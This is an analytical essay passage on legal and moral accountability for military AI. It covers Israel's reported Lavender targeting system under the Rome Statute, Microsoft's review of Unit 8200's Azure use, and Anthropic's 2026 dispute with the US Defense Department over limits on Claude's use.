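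Some critics fear that a fixed price would make civilian deaths an ordinary expense, which a rich state could decide it can afford. Payment would not have to replace criminal trials or existing duties of reparation, however, and states often pay nothing today. An enemy might also hide weapons among civilians, knowing that the attacker would have to pay for the dead. Splitting the payment between the two sides could reduce that incentive, but it would bring back the arguments about blame that strict liability is meant to avoid.

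The narrower version from 2016 also has a loophole that the broader version removes. If only autonomous weapons triggered liability, a military could avoid paying by requiring an operator to press a button, even if the operator approved every target without looking.

A state that has to pay for every mistake has a financial reason to find out what went wrong, and could try to recover money from a vendor whose software failed. It would have no similar reason to share its findings, so a family could receive full compensation without ever learning why the missile was fired.

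## Israel's Lavender system and individual criminal responsibility

A criminal case, unlike a claim for compensation from a state, requires proof of what a particular person did and what they knew or intended. This is hard to prove when a decision relied partly on software. The most disputed example is Lavender, a system Israel reportedly used to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. No prosecutor appears to have charged anyone over its use.

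### What the 2024 investigation reported

In April 2024, the Israeli sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call published *‘Lavender’*, an investigation that drew on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. All six had served in the war and worked with AI that generated targets. Abraham (2024) wrote that the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

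According to Fortune (2024), which could not verify the claims, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The training data reportedly included civil defense workers, so the software may have learned to treat ordinary emergency work as a sign of being a militant.

The officers said that about two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. About 90% had the links to Hamas that the system had attributed to them. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to confirm that it was a man, and said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp".

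Forces usually bombed the marked men at home at night, because intelligence staff found it easier to locate them there. A tracking tool called Where's Daddy? alerted officers when one of them entered his family's house. NAZA Documentary (2026), the website of a later film, repeats the investigation's report that officers were allowed to kill 15 to 20 civilians for each junior suspect and more than 100 for a senior commander.

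### The denial and the evidence since

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told The Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. The IDF also denied using any AI system to identify terrorist operatives or to try to predict whether someone is one. It said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently.

Parts of both accounts could be true, since a database can store scores that a model has calculated, and officers can skip a check that a directive requires. The denial about prediction is harder to accept because, that same month, The Guardian reported on a 2023 talk in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, a signals intelligence unit, described using machine learning to find unknown militants by starting from known ones.

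The Washington Post later reported that senior military officers had debated whether the software's recommendations received enough scrutiny, according to The Jerusalem Post. The military replied that its tools had reduced harm to civilians and that an officer had to sign off on every recommendation, according to the NZ Herald's reprint of the report.

*‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), a documentary presented in September 2026, uses interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. One officer described hundreds of cases in which he had known that a family was at home, sometimes from the sound of a television or a crying baby, and had then cleared the strike. The film corroborates the earlier reports less strongly than the number of interviewees suggests, because Abraham worked on both and some of the testimony had already appeared in those reports.

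The military published a detailed rebuttal on October 1. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, quotes the military's statement that AI "has never independently selected targets to strike". This denial is narrower than the one from 2024, because a system can propose people without selecting them independently. The military also said that its directives had never automatically approved strikes that endangered a fixed number of civilians.

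The two sides also disagree about what the witnesses could have known. On September 11 the IDF said that nobody could verify whether the interviewees had even served. Two weeks later a military official said that all of them had served in only the first of seven targeting stages, according to i24NEWS's *IDF: ‘NAZA’ documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (2026). The official may have inferred this from the film, but was still making a confident claim about unidentified people. The Guardian, which produced the film, answered that some of them had taken part in the final approval of strikes.

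The military could settle part of the dispute by publishing how often officers rejected the software's recommendations. i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA as it becomes available to watch* (2026) reports that the military had not done so by December 7. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully test the claims without access to the systems.

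### Working through the numbers

If Lavender marked 37,000 people and was wrong about 10% of them, it marked about 3,700 people in error. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review the whole list in about 206 hours, and would pass an error every 200 seconds on average. Slower checks would have needed more staff:

| Time per person | Total time for 37,000 people | Officers needed to finish in 30 eight-hour shifts |
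|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 6,167 hours | 26 |
| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | 155 |

The Israeli army had called up hundreds of thousands of reservists, so it could probably have found 26 people to do longer checks for a month, though analysts who speak Arabic and can read raw intelligence are much scarcer than soldiers. The table therefore weakens the excuse that longer checks were impossible, at least when the attack did not have to happen that day.

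The calculation does not show how many people died by mistake, because nobody has published how many of the 37,000 the military attacked, and officers may have removed some names. The error rate is also imprecise. If the sample contained 300 people, the true rate could plausibly have been about 7% to 13%, or 2,400 to 5,000 people. The error rate would have risen if commanders lowered the score threshold to get more targets.

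The sample was checked for links to Hamas, not for whether the people in it were lawful targets. A clerk in a Hamas-run ministry might have counted as a correct result. The error rate also excludes relatives and neighbors, who could die even when the system was right. It does not show that Lavender was worse than human analysts, because nobody has published the analysts' error rate for the same task.

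### Intent and knowledge

The Rome Statute of 1998 is the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals. Two of the war crimes listed in the statute are especially relevant here. One is intentionally directing attacks against civilians. The other is launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage.

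Article 30 sets the mental element for the court's crimes unless another rule provides otherwise. A prosecutor must prove both intent and knowledge:

- **Intent.** The person means to engage in the conduct. As for its consequences, the person either means to cause them or is aware that they will occur in the ordinary course of events.
- **Knowledge.** The person is aware that a circumstance exists, such as a target being a civilian, or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events.

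The word "will" largely excludes recklessness, though the court's judges disagreed about this at first. In 2007, in the case against the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, a panel held that a person could have intent if they foresaw a possible result and accepted it. In 2009, in the case against Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician and commander, another panel rejected that reading and required virtual certainty. The appeals judges in Lubanga's case also required virtual certainty in 2014.

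A prosecutor could still argue that the crime of attacking civilians has its own, lower standard. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness in the Galić case, and the UN mission relied on it for its war-crime finding on Minab. But that tribunal was interpreting "willfully", whereas the Rome Statute uses "intentionally", so the argument might well fail.

### A commander who knows the error rate

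Suppose a commander has read the sample results and knows that one name in ten is wrong. Each strike then has a 10% chance of targeting a civilian. The commander knows that a mistake may happen but not that it will, so the court would probably acquit under its current standard.

Mistakes become almost certain over many strikes. If each target has a 90% chance of being correct and errors are independent, the chance that 50 in a row are all correct is about 0.5%. Over 1,000 strikes, the commander should expect about 100 mistakes. A prosecutor would base the charge on the order to adopt the lists, because whoever gave it was virtually certain that some strikes would hit misidentified civilians.

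The defense could reply that the law judges each attack separately. Ben Daniel (2026), in the highly critical *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, objects to this feature, arguing that thousands of individually approved strikes can conceal the overall result. The defense could also say that the commander directed every attack at a suspected militant and regretted the errors.

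Another defense, which is harder to answer, is that any army that fights for long enough knows some of its targets will be wrong, with or without AI. If knowing this were a crime, every commander of a large air campaign would be guilty. A prosecutor would therefore need more evidence, such as a rejected proposal to spend ten minutes on each name, and even that would mostly establish recklessness. A very high error rate would make the case easier, because a commander who knew that six names in ten were wrong could hardly claim to be aiming at militants.

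Officers can commit the crime of excessive harm even if they identify the target correctly. If they bomb a house at night to kill one suspected junior militant, knowing that 15 relatives are inside, the relatives' deaths are close to certain whether or not the man is a militant. The dispute is then about whether that harm was clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage, which a 10% error rate reduces by only a tenth.

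Missed targets could reduce the advantage further. Abraham and Szor write that in many cases the target was not there. If that happened one time in three (an invented figure), a commander who knew both this rate and Lavender's error rate should have counted on only 60% of the advantage. Records of how many civilian deaths officers accepted for each rank of target would probably help a prosecutor more than Lavender's error rate.

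### Command responsibility

Article 28 lets the court convict military commanders for crimes that their forces committed. The prosecutor must prove that:

1. the commander had effective control over the people who committed the crimes;
2. the commander knew about the crimes or should have known;
3. the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them, or to refer them for investigation;
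4. the crimes resulted from the commander's failure to exercise proper control.

The "should have known" standard in Article 28 is close to negligence, which would help a prosecutor, but the article requires a crime by a subordinate. An officer who spent 20 seconds on a name and honestly believed the man was a militant has probably not committed one. Lavender cannot be the subordinate, because software cannot commit a crime. If each officer made an honest mistake, the commander is not liable under Article 28, however foreseeable the mistakes were.

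The article would apply, for example, if officers kept approving strikes after learning that particular targets were civilians, and their commander saw this in damage reports and did nothing. Even then, a conviction could be overturned on appeal. The court convicted Bemba in 2016 over crimes by his troops in the Central African Republic, but appeals judges acquitted him in 2018, partly because the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties of controlling troops while he was in another country.

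### Who might face charges

Several people contribute to a strike, and a prosecutor would need different evidence against each:

| Person | What the prosecutor must prove | Likely defense |
|---|---|---|
| Operator who approved the target | They knew the target was a civilian, or knew the harm would be clearly excessive | An honest mistake based on the system's output |
| Commander who adopted the lists | They ordered a crime with the necessary intent, or failed to stop a subordinate's crime | The attacks were aimed at militants, and every campaign has errors |
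| Developer | They helped in order to make the crime easier, or knowingly contributed to a group's criminal plan | They built an analysis tool, and others decided how to use it |
| Minister | They ordered the crimes, or knew of them or ignored clear information about them and failed to act | They set goals and left targeting to the military |

An operator cannot use obedience to an order as a defense if the order was manifestly unlawful. But an order to trust a database that is right nine times out of ten may not be manifestly unlawful, especially to a junior officer who has never seen the sample results.

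The developer is the hardest to convict. A developer who measured the error rate and reported it honestly has given the commander the information needed to use the system carefully. Concealing a high error rate is far worse, but even a developer who did so might not have wanted civilians to die.

A prosecutor building a case against a minister would look for evidence of what the government wanted. Ben Daniel cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, in which Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000. When the chief of staff said the army did not have that many approved targets, Netanyahu reportedly answered, "I don't care about targets." If a witness confirmed this in court, it would be strong evidence of the pressure on targeting staff. The prosecutor would still have to connect it to particular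 attacks, and the defense would call it an outburst in the days after the Hamas massacre.

### The responsibility gap argument

Some philosophers think that the difficulty goes deeper than evidence. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Together their reasoning runs as follows:

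1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for a death only if they could foresee and control what caused it.
2. A learning system acts on patterns that nobody wrote into it, so its developers cannot foresee whom it will choose.
3. The commander who uses the system cannot foresee or control its choices either.
4. It makes no sense to punish the machine, which cannot suffer.
5. Therefore nobody can fairly answer for the death.

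Sparrow concluded that using weapons that choose whom to attack by themselves is wrong, because a war can be just only if someone can answer for the killing. Officers approved Lavender's suggestions, so his argument applies to Lavender only if their approval was a formality, as some of them say it was.

The claim about the commander is the weakest step because it confuses predicting which people Lavender would wrongly mark with predicting how many. Nobody could predict which people, but the officers who ran the sample could predict roughly how many, and the commander could decide whether to use the list, demand longer checks or raise the threshold. Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that commanders have control over whether an autonomous weapon causes harm, and that being in command can therefore make them responsible. On this view, a commander's responsibility comes from the decision to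 deploy the system.

Sparrow considered a version of this reply, in which an officer who fires long-range artillery knows that some shells will stray and accepts responsibility for them. Sparrow answered that the comparison becomes less fair as a weapon becomes more autonomous. That may be right about a highly autonomous weapon, but Lavender is closer to the artillery because someone had measured its error rate.

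Another reply, which Marcus Schulzke made in 2013, is that developers and the military chain of command should share responsibility according to what each contributed. This matches how such systems work, but a small share of the blame may not be enough for a criminal conviction.

The replies succeed as accounts of moral blame. In criminal law, however, a commander who deploys a system with a known error rate has usually been reckless, and the ICC generally requires more than recklessness. The gap in criminal responsibility in the Lavender case therefore comes mainly from Article 30 of the Rome Statute. States could close it by amending the statute or by prosecuting recklessness in their own courts, and neither would require them to resolve questions about machine learning.

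### How far people defer to machines

An operator's defense depends partly on whether ordinary people can resist confident advice from a machine. Salatino, Prével, Caspar and Lo Bue tested this with military cadets in a 2025 study. The cadets played drone operators who had to weigh the presence of enemies against the risk to civilians. They completed one block without AI, one with an aggressive AI and one with a cautious AI. The AI's advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult situations. They also reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI, which is worrying for any system that relies mainly on human sign-off as a safeguard.

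Holbrook and colleagues found much stronger deference among civilians in 2024. In two experiments with more than 500 people, participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to identify one from memory and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot gave a random opinion, and participants could change their answer. When the robot's opinion differed from theirs, they changed their minds in most cases, and about two-thirds of the time in the larger experiment. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

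The West Point study found far less deference, with cadets switching to a wrong answer in an estimated 8.3% of trials in which the AI was wrong. If 100 people were wrongly marked and a reviewer working alone would catch 70 of the errors, a reviewer who switched at the cadets' rate would still catch about 62. A reviewer who gave in on two-thirds of those 70, as in the robot experiment, would catch only about 23. The tasks were too different to say which figure is closer to a real targeting unit.

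Experience with AI may not steadily improve people's judgment about when to trust it. In a study published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least knowledge of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect leveled off among people who knew more. A short training course could therefore make some officers trust AI more without making them better at judging its outputs.

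All these experiments gave people some evidence of their own, such as a picture. According to the officers, the Lavender reviewers often checked only whether the target was male, and the army did not require them to check anything else. If that account is accurate, the reviewers were following a procedure rather than being fooled by a machine, and the person who approved the procedure is more to blame than the person who followed it.

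### Who could investigate

Israel's military investigators have the best access, because they can demand the logs and question officers. The Military Advocate General, the army's chief lawyer, decides whether to open a criminal investigation. Israeli law also makes it a crime to cause death recklessly or negligently, so an Israeli prosecutor would not face the same obstacle as the ICC. But the Military Advocate General's office also gives commanders legal advice on targeting, so it could be investigating a practice that its own lawyers had approved.

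The military says its assessments have led to reviews of hundreds of incidents, but it has not published one that examines Lavender's role in a strike. Action on Armed Violence, a British research group, looked at 52 Israeli investigations that English-language media had reported by June 2025 and found that 88% had ended without a finding of fault or remained unresolved. The sample covers only cases that attracted press attention.

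Israel's Supreme Court can review the army's policies and order the state to change them, but it cannot convict anyone in such a case. In a 2006 ruling on targeted killings, it held that before attacking a civilian who takes part in fighting, the army needs thoroughly verified information about that person's identity and activities. A 20-second check of a target's sex would fall far short of that standard. The court also required an independent investigation after an attack into whether the army had identified the right person. The army could argue that the court was considering individual operations, not a full-scale war. The court does not appear to have ruled on any AI targeting system.

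The ICC can act only if Israel is unwilling or unable to carry out a genuine investigation itself. Israel has not joined the court and rejects its jurisdiction, but Palestine joined in 2015, and judges ruled in 2021 that the court could consider crimes committed in Gaza. In November 2024 the court issued arrest warrants for Netanyahu and the former defense minister Yoav Gallant, mainly over allegations of starvation, murder and persecution. The judges also found reasonable grounds to hold both men responsible, as civilian superiors, for attacks on civilians, but the prosecution's material supported that finding for only two incidents. The court's public summary does not mention AI.

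To build a case around Lavender, ICC prosecutors would need the sample results, the order that adopted the lists and a witness willing to testify about both. The IDF says soldiers who see a violation, including those who appear in the film, must report it. But according to NAZA Documentary, Netanyahu proposed stripping citizenship from people who "defame IDF soldiers", which gives the interviewees a good reason to stay anonymous.

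## Microsoft's review of an Israeli intelligence unit's use of its services

Microsoft, an American company, holds some of the evidence about Israel's wartime intelligence systems. It sells the Israeli defense ministry storage, computing power and AI services through Azure, its cloud platform, which lets customers rent capacity in Microsoft's data centers. In May 2025 Microsoft reviewed its work for the ministry and found no breach of its terms. In September it disabled some of these services for one military unit, after journalists reported that the unit was using Azure to store Palestinians' phone calls.

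### The first review

In February 2025, the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was nearly 200 times what it had been before the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, based on Microsoft's internal usage data (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, 2025). An Israeli intelligence officer said the military used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, which it could cross-check with its own targeting systems. One officer had seen targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew.

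Employees protested, and several interrupted a speech by the company's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman (Combs, 2025, *Microsoft Gaza accusations*). In mid-May, Microsoft (2025) said that an internal review and further fact-finding by an outside firm, including interviews with dozens of employees, had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken the terms of service.

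Microsoft conceded that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. It also could not see into the ministry's government cloud, which other companies support. Its finding of "no evidence" therefore covered only part of the ministry's possible use of its products. Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025) add in *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* that the company did not name the outside firm, publish its report or say whether anyone had consulted the Israeli military.

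### The stored phone calls

On August 6, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call published a joint investigation of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and on leaked company documents. In late 2021 the unit's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Engineers from both organizations then built a separate area of Azure for the unit. The unit had held the calls of tens of thousands of suspects on its own servers, and Azure enabled it to store those of millions of people.

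Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources insisted that the project had also saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

Microsoft replied that it had worked with the unit on cybersecurity and had not known of any surveillance of civilians. The IDF said Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's announcement in May that it sold cloud and AI services to the defense ministry.

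Microsoft then hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On September 25, Microsoft's president told employees that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of The Guardian's reporting (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). The evidence included the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith said Microsoft had disabled certain subscriptions but would continue its cybersecurity work for Israel. Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025) called this an important first step and urged Microsoft to review all its business with the Israeli authorities.

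### What a cloud vendor can see

A cloud company has to measure what its customers use in order to bill them. It also keeps records to run the service, and its staff correspond with customers. Each kind of record could tell an investigator something different:

| Record | What the vendor can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Billing data | How much storage, computing and AI each account uses, and in which region | What the files contain |
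| Account settings | Which services the customer has switched on, and who administers them | What the customer wants them for |
| Service logs | Which functions an application calls, when and how often | The words or images it processes, unless the log includes them |
| Emails and support requests | What the customer told the vendor's staff | What the customer left out |
| Stored content | Potentially everything in the files, if the vendor holds the encryption keys and may open them | How officers used the information |
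| Isolated or classified networks | Usually nothing, unless the vendor's staff work there | Almost everything |

Billing data alone doesn't show what kind of data a customer is storing. According to +972 Magazine, the leaked documents suggest that Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in July 2025, enough for about 200 million hours of audio. The same space would hold about five million hours of drone video at five megabits per second, which an army might store for many ordinary reasons. Service logs could help distinguish the two, since an account that sends millions of short recordings to an Arabic transcription service is probably not storing drone video.

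Employees who work with the customer may know things that no log records. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to learn exactly what the unit was storing. But the source said "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out," since the executives knew the unit had run out of space for audio files.

Smith wrote that Microsoft does not open customers' content "in this type of investigation". This privacy promise would apply even where the company was technically able to read a file. Customers can make their data practically impossible for Microsoft to read by encrypting it themselves before uploading it.

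Microsoft could not reconstruct a strike even with full access to its own systems. Suppose a bad translation turns a harmless remark into a threat, and an officer nominates the speaker as a target. Microsoft's logs might show that the ministry's account translated a three-minute recording at 14:03, and which version of the model it used. An investigator would need the recording and the translation to find the error, and the military's target file to learn whether anyone relied on the translation.

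### Why the second review found more

Covington's team did not open the ministry's files either. Smith listed financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages among the records they used, and Microsoft presumably already had most of these in May. The main difference seems to have been that the investigators now had a precise allegation, so they knew which unit, data centers and kind of file to look for. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian had sources with information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

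Some employees may also have withheld information. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, argues that the first review cleared Microsoft partly because the best-informed people shared the least information with the reviewers. The general manager of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary and other senior staff have since left, and the Israeli business now comes under Microsoft France. These changes are consistent with the institute's account, which Microsoft has not publicly confirmed.

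Employees could also have stayed silent in good faith. A person with an Israeli security clearance may be legally barred from telling headquarters in the United States what a project is for. Microsoft has since promised to re-examine how it manages clearances in some countries, which suggests that clearances had caused problems.

The second review also addressed a narrower question, about stored calls and surveillance. Microsoft has never publicly established whether the recordings helped anyone choose a target.

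### What Microsoft published

Microsoft chose the investigators and decided what to publish. Lawyers directed both reviews, which often lets a company keep the results confidential under attorney-client privilege. In August 2025 Microsoft promised to share the factual findings. In May 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, joined Amnesty International and others in a letter asking for the findings. EFF later complained that outsiders had to guess whether the manager's departure was connected to the review.

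Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, released in June, covers the evidence in one short paragraph and adds nothing to what Smith had announced. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* points out that the summary omits the departures in Israel. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) criticizes the lack of any remedy for the people harmed. Microsoft could fairly say that details of a military customer's systems are sensitive. However, the investors attribute at least 635 subscriptions to the Israeli military, and Microsoft could have disclosed how many of them it disabled without revealing what they were used for.

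Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms. This was a limited form of challenge, open only to the customer. Palestinians whose calls the unit had recorded could not take part, and most would have had no way to find out whether their calls were in the archive.

Microsoft also announced changes to its procedures. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) reports that these include stronger checks before the company signs national security contracts. That is probably the best time for a vendor to ask questions, because the customer still needs its agreement. However, the summary includes almost no deadlines and no commitment to have outsiders check the results.

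### What a customer loses

When a vendor withdraws, a military customer can lose software built around its needs, and replacing it can take time and money. If a translation service stopped during an operation, analysts might have to work with worse information, which could endanger civilians as well as soldiers. Microsoft reduced that risk by disabling particular subscriptions and leaving the rest active.

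The unit may not be without the services it lost for long. Microsoft's summary cites press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. The unit could then continue the surveillance, but Microsoft would no longer have current records of it. Google and Amazon also sell cloud services to the Israeli military, and EFF argues that neither has been as responsive as Microsoft. A vendor's refusal is therefore a weak remedy unless its competitors refuse too.

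### Should a company police an army?

Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University told Biesecker and colleagues that Microsoft's terms were like a tank manufacturer telling a country how it could use its tanks, which she called "a new world". The objection is that a government answers to voters and courts for how it fights, while Microsoft's executives answer mainly to shareholders and could cut off an army over bad publicity without knowing the military reasons for its actions.

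Smith replies that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" and, like any company, decides what to sell. The ministry had accepted terms that prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. The comparison with tanks is also imperfect, because a tank's manufacturer need not be involved after delivery, while a cloud company runs its service every day.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, support this reply. They are not legally binding, but Microsoft has committed to following them. Under the principles, companies should investigate the risk that their products contribute to abuses, use their influence to prevent harm, and consider ending a relationship if that fails. They should also weigh any harm that ending it might cause. IHRB stresses that companies need to make more thorough checks in conflict zones.

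These arguments justify refusing a customer, but they do not make a vendor a good judge of military operations. A ban on mass surveillance is fairly easy to apply, because investigators mainly have to find out what kind of data the customer collects and from whom. Microsoft's terms also prohibit unlawful harm, but to apply that rule to an airstrike, the company would have to know what military gain and how many civilian deaths the commander expected, and its own records would contain neither.

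### Pressure from employees, shareholders and regulators

Employees had raised concerns since 2024, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice, and Microsoft fired four workers who took part in protests in 2025. The group also cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft had asked the FBI for help tracking protests and flagged internal emails containing words such as "Gaza". Microsoft is entitled to stop people from disrupting its events, but such measures may discourage the employees most likely to notice misuse from reporting it.

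Microsoft's *Additional Proxy Materials* (2025), filed that November, describes a new channel through which employees can anonymously report concerns about how customers use the company's technology. The channel lets them alert headquarters without going to the press, though the company still decides what to do with a report. Protests continued, and ynet's *הצטרפו לאינתיפאדת עובדים. מיקרוסופט מזינה רצח עם בפלסטין* (2026) describes a technician in Italy who resigned over the company's support for Unit 8200.

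In December 2025 Microsoft's shareholders rejected a proposal for a report on whether the company's human rights checks work. Microsoft recorded 26.34% support. According to GeekWire, a technology news site, one of the two main firms that advise investors on voting had backed the proposal and the other had opposed it. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL, 2025) welcomed the defeat and called the proposal an attempt to target Israel. The proposal covered misuse by any customer, although Israel was the main example in the campaign.

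A quarter of the vote is a lot for a shareholder proposal that the board opposes. The investors behind a new version held more than $300 million in shares, about 0.01% of a company worth roughly $3 trillion, so they need the support of large funds. In the new text, reproduced by IPJC (2026), a Catholic justice group, they argue that journalists found misuse that Microsoft's own checks had missed. Shareholders were due to vote on it on December 8, 2026. Even if it passed, the board could leave proprietary information out of the report it published.

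Regulators have more power because they can demand records that a company would rather keep private. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties filed a data protection complaint in December 2025. A year later, two advocacy groups asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Al Munasseq, an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits. Anadolu Agency's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app* reports that the groups relied on leaked technical logs, which they say link the app's security and login functions to Microsoft servers in the Netherlands. No ruling on either complaint has become public.

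On the same day, Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026) announced a second warning to the company and its executives about its Israeli contracts. Foreign victims would struggle to sue in the United States after the Supreme Court's *Cisco* ruling, so European law may be the greater risk for Microsoft. According to +972 Magazine, the Israeli Justice Ministry warned in 2022 that European supply-chain laws could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. Officials also feared that lawsuits abroad could force providers to hand over the stored data.

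## Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense over permitted uses

Microsoft withdrew a few services from a military customer and kept the rest of the business. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had much more difficulty restricting its own customer. In February 2026 it refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created mainly for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

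### The policy and the two refusals

Judge Rita Lin set out the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic let them use it to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but its terms always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Department of Defense accepted these terms at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

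That fall the two sides began negotiating over GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, and the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this demand general policy by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, so that a vendor could not forbid anything the law allows. In practice, the department's lawyers are the first to decide what the law allows. A fully autonomous weapon can be lawful because Directive 3000.09 does not require manual control.

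Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, Hegseth told its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company's concerns were "understandable", but gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs. Lin later pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

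Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology but gave the department and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The air campaign against Iran began the following day, and Claude was reportedly still in use.

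Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. A four-page memo from Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the reasons for it. On March 4, the day Anthropic received notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." On March 5 the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all department systems within 180 days.

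### Who should decide

The department mainly argues that if a company can add its own prohibitions to the laws Congress writes, an unelected executive can block an operation that the government considers lawful and necessary. The same democratic argument arose over Microsoft's terms. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quotes the acting attorney general as writing in April that operational control belongs to the Commander-in-Chief and not to a tech company.

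The department also argues on practical grounds that "mass" surveillance and "autonomous" warfare have unclear boundaries, and that an officer under attack cannot stop to negotiate what the terms mean. Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for permission to exceed a limit. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of software the military depends on. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, a diary of the July court hearing, reports that the government also argued that guardrails it did not know about could endanger troops and civilians.

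Amodei replied to the department that his proposals came from an understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing how the department ran operations. Anthropic believed Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. A crane manufacturer can similarly set a ten-ton limit without trying to run the building site.

The surveillance limit needs a different defense. Anthropic argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, US agencies can buy phone location data from commercial brokers. Analysts might use it to follow a few hundred people, but a model could help build profiles of millions. Legislators should decide whether the government may do that, though, and training a language model gives a company no special authority to make that decision.

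Neither side seriously disputed that Anthropic could still decline to sell software for a purpose it objected to, or that the department could buy from another vendor. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch. The lawsuits were about how far the government could go beyond ending the contract.

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic filed two suits on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two laws, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It challenged one designation and the orders of February 27 in the district court in California. It challenged the other designation in the federal appeals court in Washington known as the D.C. Circuit, which directly hears challenges under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In both courts Anthropic argued that the government had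 punished it for its speech, denied it a fair hearing and exceeded the powers Congress had granted.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Measures under review | Trump's and Hegseth's orders of February 27 and one designation | Exclusion from the department's supply chain under the 2018 law |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
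| Hearing | Anthropic should have had one first | A later chance to respond was enough |
| Result | Anthropic won on August 27 | The government won 2–1 on September 25 |

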